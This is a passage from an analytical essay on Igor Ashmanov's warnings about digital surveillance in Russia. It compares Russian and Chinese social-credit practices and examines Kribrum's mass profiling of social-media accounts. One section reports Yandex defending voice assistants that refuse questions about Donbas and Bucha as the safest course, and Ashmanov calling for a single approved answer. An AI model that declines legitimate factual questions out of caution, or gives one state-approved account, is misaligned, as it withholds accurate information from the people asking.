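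Still, the episode fell short of total control. It took several officials acting together, the trick was so crude that the depositors noticed at once, and the city disciplined five people after a national outcry. A fragmented bureaucracy gives some protection, since officials in one office may not know about or like what another office is doing. It is hard to tell how much protection from a case that became famous, because a dozen people with red codes and no press coverage might never have got an explanation.

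The reply therefore preserves the warning but changes its subject. If the danger is what happened in Zhengzhou, a ban on social ratings would not address it, and the concern is any compulsory system that an official can quietly switch off for a chosen person.

### What Russia shares with China

Russia's practices most closely match the Chinese system in the treatment of debtors. Russian bailiffs can bar people who ignore a judgment from leaving the country and, for some debts such as child support, suspend their driving licences. These measures are essentially the same as the Chinese court blacklist, yet few Russians would call them a digital concentration camp. The risk categories that Russian banks apply to business clients resemble the Chinese regulators' lists, and Russian credit scores serve much the same purpose as Sesame Credit, with fewer perks.

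The conscription register also works like a blacklist, but it is harsher than China's court list in one respect, because it restricts people without a court judgment. Chinese debtors are barred from buying train tickets only after a court has ruled against them. The Russian registry of "controlled persons" for migrants has no real counterpart in social credit. The closest Chinese system is the police platform in Xinjiang, which combines records from checkpoints, phones and other sources and picks out people, mostly Uyghurs and other Muslims, for investigation.

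Nothing in Russia resembles the old Rongcheng scheme. Moscow's Active Citizen programme, which began in 2014 to give residents points for voting in city polls, is more like the revised version, since joining is voluntary and the worst outcome is winning nothing. *Скоринговые системы как способ оценки социального благополучия граждан* (Sokolov and Grebenko, 2025) describes scoring as a method that many states have carried over from finance to social behaviour, so the idea is circulating among Russian scholars.

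Some of those scholars view the Chinese system fairly favourably. Naumenko and Sekretareva (2022) define it by its aim of encouraging honest, law-abiding behaviour and raising trust. The subtitle of their paper, *Китайская система социального кредита*, poses the question of whether the system is a dystopia or a source of public well-being. In *Китайская система социального кредитования*, Krisyuk (2024) sees it as combining the "dictatorship of law" with harmony and trust. Articles like these could make a Russian version easier to defend, but they don't show that anyone in government is planning one.

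Russian officials openly admire China's control of information. In Interfax's *State Duma speaker proposes studying China's AI regulation practices* (2025), Vyacheslav Volodin praised the Chinese for defending their sovereignty and "protecting citizens from destructive content", and suggested asking them how they had done it. Kabirova (2025), at the Russian foreign ministry's university, considers Chinese internet censorship adequate and accepted by society. If Russia is copying China, it is doing so most visibly in this area, which has little to do with credit records. The area is also awkward for Ashmanov, whose company monitors social media.

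## His remedies, and the monitoring and censorship he accepts

Ashmanov's main remedy is to let people opt out. The right he asked for in 2020 combines two rights, one to protect a digital identity and one to stop using digital technology. These differ, since one person may want to keep using a bank's app while controlling what the bank stores, and another may throw away their phone and still have a file at the tax service.

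### What he wants, and how much of it Russia has

If people had a right to stop using digital technology, the premise that they cannot opt out would no longer hold. Russia has adopted such a right only in part. *The Right to Refuse from Digital Technologies* (Fedotov, Naumov and colleagues, 2024) traces the first part to the Orthodox campaign against taxpayer numbers. In 2006 the state partly gave in and changed the Tax Code to let people who weren't in business give their personal details on tax papers instead of the number. Since September 2024, schools and universities have also had to offer teaching without electronic learning to any student who applies to refuse it. In healthcare, by contrast, the health minister announced in December 2023 that doctors would have to give up paper records the following year.

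The general right exists only in non-binding documents. In a report of late 2021, the Human Rights Council declared that citizens may refuse to deal with the state electronically without explaining why. In 2022, a working group wrote the draft concept that Putin had ordered, which called for equal rights for people who use information technology and people who don't, whatever their reasons. The government had still not approved it when Fedotov and colleagues wrote. A year later, in *The principle of dispositivity in Civil Law*, Volos (2025) still counted the existence of such a right among the most problematic questions in the field.

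Technology companies and some officials object that these protections would slow the digital economy, and that most people gladly trade some rights for convenience. Fedotov and colleagues surveyed more than 200 people about this around a media law conference. 72% wanted the law to guarantee a choice about using driverless transport. But only 13% wanted to ban automated systems for selecting job candidates, and the largest group, 37%, would let employers use them if candidates were told. These specialists don't represent Russians in general, but they seem to mind compulsion more than automation, which is roughly Ashmanov's emphasis too.

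But his remedy, a right not to use a technology, doesn't stop officials from using that technology on the person who refuses. To help a man who gives up his phone but stays in the conscription register, the law would have to make an unread electronic summons invalid.

Protecting a person's digital identity could fill the gap, and it bears directly on linking and profiling. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's account of the round table does not record what Ashmanov thought this protection should include, beyond a stronger legal framework for information security. If people could see their combined record, correct it and refuse new links, the profile would be much less dangerous. Russian law already lets people ask a company or agency what data it holds on them and demand corrections, but they have to ask each holder separately, which is little use against a record assembled from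 dozens of them. Viktor Naumov, one of Fedotov's co-authors, also stressed the need to protect digital identity at the event.

Liability for leaks is harder to credit to him as a remedy. The only basis is the editor's summary in Накануне.RU in July 2026, which contains a complaint that nobody is held responsible but no proposal. Russia had already toughened its penalties. Since May 2025 a company that leaks ordinary personal data on a large scale has faced a fine of up to 15 million roubles, or up to 3% of its annual revenue for a repeat offence. So the complaint is presumably about enforcement. A fine linked to revenue also means little to a ministry, and none of the money goes to the people whose records leaked. Even strict liability for leaks would only partly address the premise that nobody answers for errors, because it wouldn't cover a man wrongly stopped at the border because of the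 register.

No dated proposal by Ashmanov to restrict algorithmic decisions has been found, and his objection to the Perm cameras is the closest he comes to proposing a limit on data collection. Article 16 of Russia's personal data law forbids basing decisions that have legal consequences for a person solely on automated processing. On paper this contradicts the premise that algorithms decide and nobody answers for it, but the law makes exceptions where the person has consented in writing or where a federal law allows the decision and includes safeguards. In these cases the holder of the data must explain the procedure, accept an objection and reply within thirty days. The second exception is more serious because the state writes the federal laws, and the travel ban for men who ignore a summons comes from such a law.

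### Kribrum

Ashmanov founded Kribrum in 2010 with Natalya Kasperskaya, his co-author on *Digital Hygiene*. It began as a service for brands, and in 2013 companies paid 50,000 to 200,000 roubles a month to learn what people were writing about them online. Kribrum's product description lists print and broadcast media, news agencies, government and company websites, social networks and blogs among the sources it monitors.

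A confidential company information sheet, which the investigative outlet iStories has published, describes a much larger operation. The sheet is undated but cannot be earlier than 2019. By then the platform was taking in 140 million messages and 40 million images a day from 447 million accounts, in Russian and the other languages of the former Soviet Union. It collected about 60% of this within an hour. Kribrum does not delete what it gathers, and had kept full texts since 2014 in a three-petabyte database.

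The platform also records likes, reposts, friend lists, group memberships and what the company calls implicit connections. It uses these to automatically build a "socio-psychological portrait" of each account and a map of its contacts, and to flag signs of risk, such as extremist activity, mass unrest or an intention to break the law. Kribrum claims long experience working with state bodies, security agencies and large companies.

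By the definitions Ashmanov's argument depends on, the portrait is very close to a digital profile and the risk flag is a crude form of scoring. If the software wrongly flagged one account in a thousand, that would be 447,000 accounts. Kribrum differs from the system he warns about in two ways. It works from what people post, with no sign in the sheet that it adds tax or medical records, and it doesn't itself refuse anyone a ticket or a loan. The customer decides what to do about a flag, which is not very reassuring when the customer is a security agency.

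No dated statement has turned up in which Ashmanov defends the profiling. The company says it studies manipulation, and that its software traces how a story spreads, separates planted stories and organised campaigns from ordinary sharing, and helps to forecast information attacks. That is a legitimate service that an election commission or a slandered business might well want. But it is hard to see why tracing a rumour requires a psychological portrait of everyone who posts.

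### One answer for a child

In May 2024 Fadeyev complained at a St Petersburg event about Alisa and Marusya, Russia's most common voice assistants. Neither would answer when asked who Donbas belongs to or what happened in Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022. He said ChatGPT at least gave one side's opinion and then the other's. Alexander Kraynov, who directs AI development at Yandex, the maker of Alisa, replied that avoiding such questions was safest because a wrong answer could get the assistant banned.

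Ashmanov went further than Fadeyev. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants*, he pointed out that companies market the assistants as companions for children and argued that nuance would be pointless. "A child should have only one answer," he said, adding that this applied to history and to teenagers.

This is defensible for a small child, since a six-year-old asking about a war probably doesn't want several competing accounts, but much less so for a sixteen-year-old, who will be eligible for the draft in two years. Somebody also has to choose the answer. Kraynov had just suggested that in practice it would be the state, when he said that the company could face criminal prosecution in some areas. Ashmanov told the round table in 2020 that schoolchildren need personal space, but he apparently doesn't think this includes hearing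 a second account of what their country did.

His position on blocking websites and VPNs is less clear, because the summary of his July 2026 interview in Накануне.RU only lists them as topics. The headline about technical means and social problems could be a criticism of blocking, or it could concern something else. That autumn, Govorit Moskva's *«Ъ»: в Минцифры предлагали добиться 95-процентной эффективности блокировки VPN* relayed a report that officials had proposed using artificial intelligence to block VPNs with 95% effectiveness. The digital development ministry replied that the current draft of its plan contained no such target.

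### Is he inconsistent?

Ashmanov could be accused of opposing the "digital concentration camp" only when others build it. In October 2020 he warned that tracking people leads to judging them, but by then a company he had co-founded had been tracking accounts for years and had probably begun judging them. He also objects to commercial firms watching children in Perm, but would let a commercial firm's software teach children one approved version of history.

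In his defence, he complained about cameras that children could not avoid and about a life that nobody can lead without a smartphone, whereas people choose to post in public, where anyone can read what they write. His views may also be politically consistent. He may object to the profiling of loyal citizens and to the power of foreign governments and private companies, but not to state control of information. This is a reconstruction, and he isn't on record as saying so, but it fits a man who helped to found a Russian nationalist party and who worries that an attacker could switch off the country's phones. It would also explain why he could sit comfortably on a council whose members, according to Riddle, will certainly not ask the president uncomfortable questions.

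The reading can be reconciled with the fact that Ashmanov criticised Russian government bodies in 2020 for digitalising everyone, because a loyal critic may think that the state is treating its own people like suspects.

The bigger problem is practical, because software has to examine everyone to identify the loyal people it is supposed to spare. Kribrum collects the posts of 447 million accounts and then flags a few of them. The standard for loyalty also changes. Since March 2022, Russians have faced fines and prison for "discrediting" the army, and an archive that goes back to 2014 contains many remarks that were legal when people made them. Someone who was a loyal citizen in 2015 can look like a risk today even if they have written nothing since.

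Monitoring of young people shows how the purposes merge. After a student shot six people dead at Perm State University in September 2021, Russia's youth agency promoted software, developed by an NGO founded at Putin's behest, that tracks "destructive subcultures" on social networks. Critics quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia develops tech for monitoring deviant behavior* (2021) feared that it could silence dissent. In March 2026 Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that a contractor for the Sverdlovsk region, in the Urals, was scanning 4.6 million teenagers' accounts around the clock. The region has only a little over four million inhabitants, so the figure must include duplicates or people from elsewhere. The officials did not name the contractor, and nothing connects it to Kribrum. The same scan looks for suicidal thoughts, "destructive" behaviour and banned content, and sends the alerts to the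 education ministry and the schools, which then intervene with the family.

A parent might be grateful for the first kind of alert and terrified of the last. The two could in principle be kept apart. A suicide-prevention service could look only for signs of self-harm, tell only a doctor and erase everything else within days. That design would enforce the distinction between protecting citizens and policing them. But it depends on limits to collection, retention and access, and no record has been found of Ashmanov proposing them. The right he does propose is of little help, because a teenager who closes her account can't take back what an archive has already copied.

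The charge of hypocrisy is only partly fair, since Ashmanov's views may be consistent in his own mind, but the distinction that would make them consistent does not hold in the systems he sells. His business does give him some technical authority when he warns that officials will use profiles to rank people, because he builds such profiles and is at least in a position to know what the software can do.

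### Others who sound like him

By 2026 the warning had become almost official. On 1 October, Putin told the Valdai Club, an annual foreign policy forum, that digital totalitarianism would be as grim and inhumane as the totalitarian societies of the past, and as much of a dead end. RT (2026) does not report that he named anyone who was building it. A year earlier, Interfax (2025) quoted him as saying that Russia was "consistently implementing" measures to protect citizens' digital rights. Together, the two statements present digital totalitarianism as a danger that the Russian state guards against.

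Fadeyev comes closest to Ashmanov's argument. In July 2026 he presented the upper house of parliament with a report warning that people are becoming objects of profiling and correction. He said that anyone can now cheaply gather more information about a person than the KGB dreamed of, that older and rural Russians lose rights because they aren't online, and that consent to data collection is a fiction when refusing means removal from digital life. He also joked that a boy who gets drunk at his graduation won't necessarily become an alcoholic, which is an objection to predictive scoring. In November, according to Life.ru, he said that surveillance and manipulation were no longer hypothetical.

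Ashmanov blames "those who own these technologies", above all Silicon Valley, and also Yandex for absorbing the advertising market. *"Главная угроза эпохи - расчеловечивание"* (2026), an account of the event in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, lists five red lines from the report. One would bar machines from writing laws or passing sentence without a human author, and another would bar autonomous systems from bringing up a child. The first would probably not cover a travel ban from the conscription register, because that is an administrative restriction, not a court sentence.

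Valery Zorkin, the chairman of the Constitutional Court, also asked for red lines, meaning absolute legal bans. In his lecture at the St Petersburg legal forum in June 2026, he spoke of total control incompatible with human dignity and of the complete loss of privacy. According to the summary in Piter.TV's *Зорькин предупредил о риске дегуманизации из-за цифровизации* (2026), he criticised surveillance capitalism, gig-work platforms and algorithmic management, so his targets were mostly companies. The omission of the state is striking because his court is one of the few bodies that could overturn a Russian surveillance law.

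Malofeev says the "digital concentration camp" will arrive in stages. Artificial intelligence first supplies information, then its recommendations become binding, and finally people lose the right to appeal. Lenta.ru reports his view that people will hand over this power themselves, out of tiredness and love of comfort. The last stage closely resembles the premise that nobody answers for a machine's errors. But Malofeev blames the developers, with their interests and ideology, and he insists that Russia must not fall behind in the AI race.

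None of this is evidence that Ashmanov persuaded anyone. Fadeyev was listing similar dangers at the 2020 round table, and the worry has many possible sources, since it appears in church pamphlets, law journals and presidential speeches. In 2020 Ashmanov also called Russian officials themselves the enthusiasts for total digitalisation, a point these four mostly leave out.

The independent critics OVD-Info and Roskomsvoboda hold the Russian authorities responsible and see political repression as the main harm. They note that a deputy head of security on the Moscow metro told a conference in February 2023 that it would be ideal to detain people before they offend. Moscow courts had ruled on five complaints from people contesting their detention through the metro's cameras, and had rejected all five. The two groups treat censorship as part of the same problem. When the state slowed down Twitter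 in 2021, it did not list the measure in any public register, and a court ruled that users had no right to challenge it. In 2023 the communications regulator launched Oculus, which searches images, videos and chats for banned content. The groups fear that it will be used to punish authors as well as to block their posts. Reporters Without Borders' *Digital Surveillance of Civil Society* similarly describes Russia's internet laws as aimed mainly at controlling the media, civil society and critics of the regime.

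Ashmanov wants individuals to be able to leave the system, whereas OVD-Info and Roskomsvoboda want independent experts to assess such technology before anyone deploys it, and want it halted if it fails. They also asked the UN human rights commissioner to urge countries to punish those who violate rights with these tools, including the developers. That could include a company that flags accounts for security agencies.
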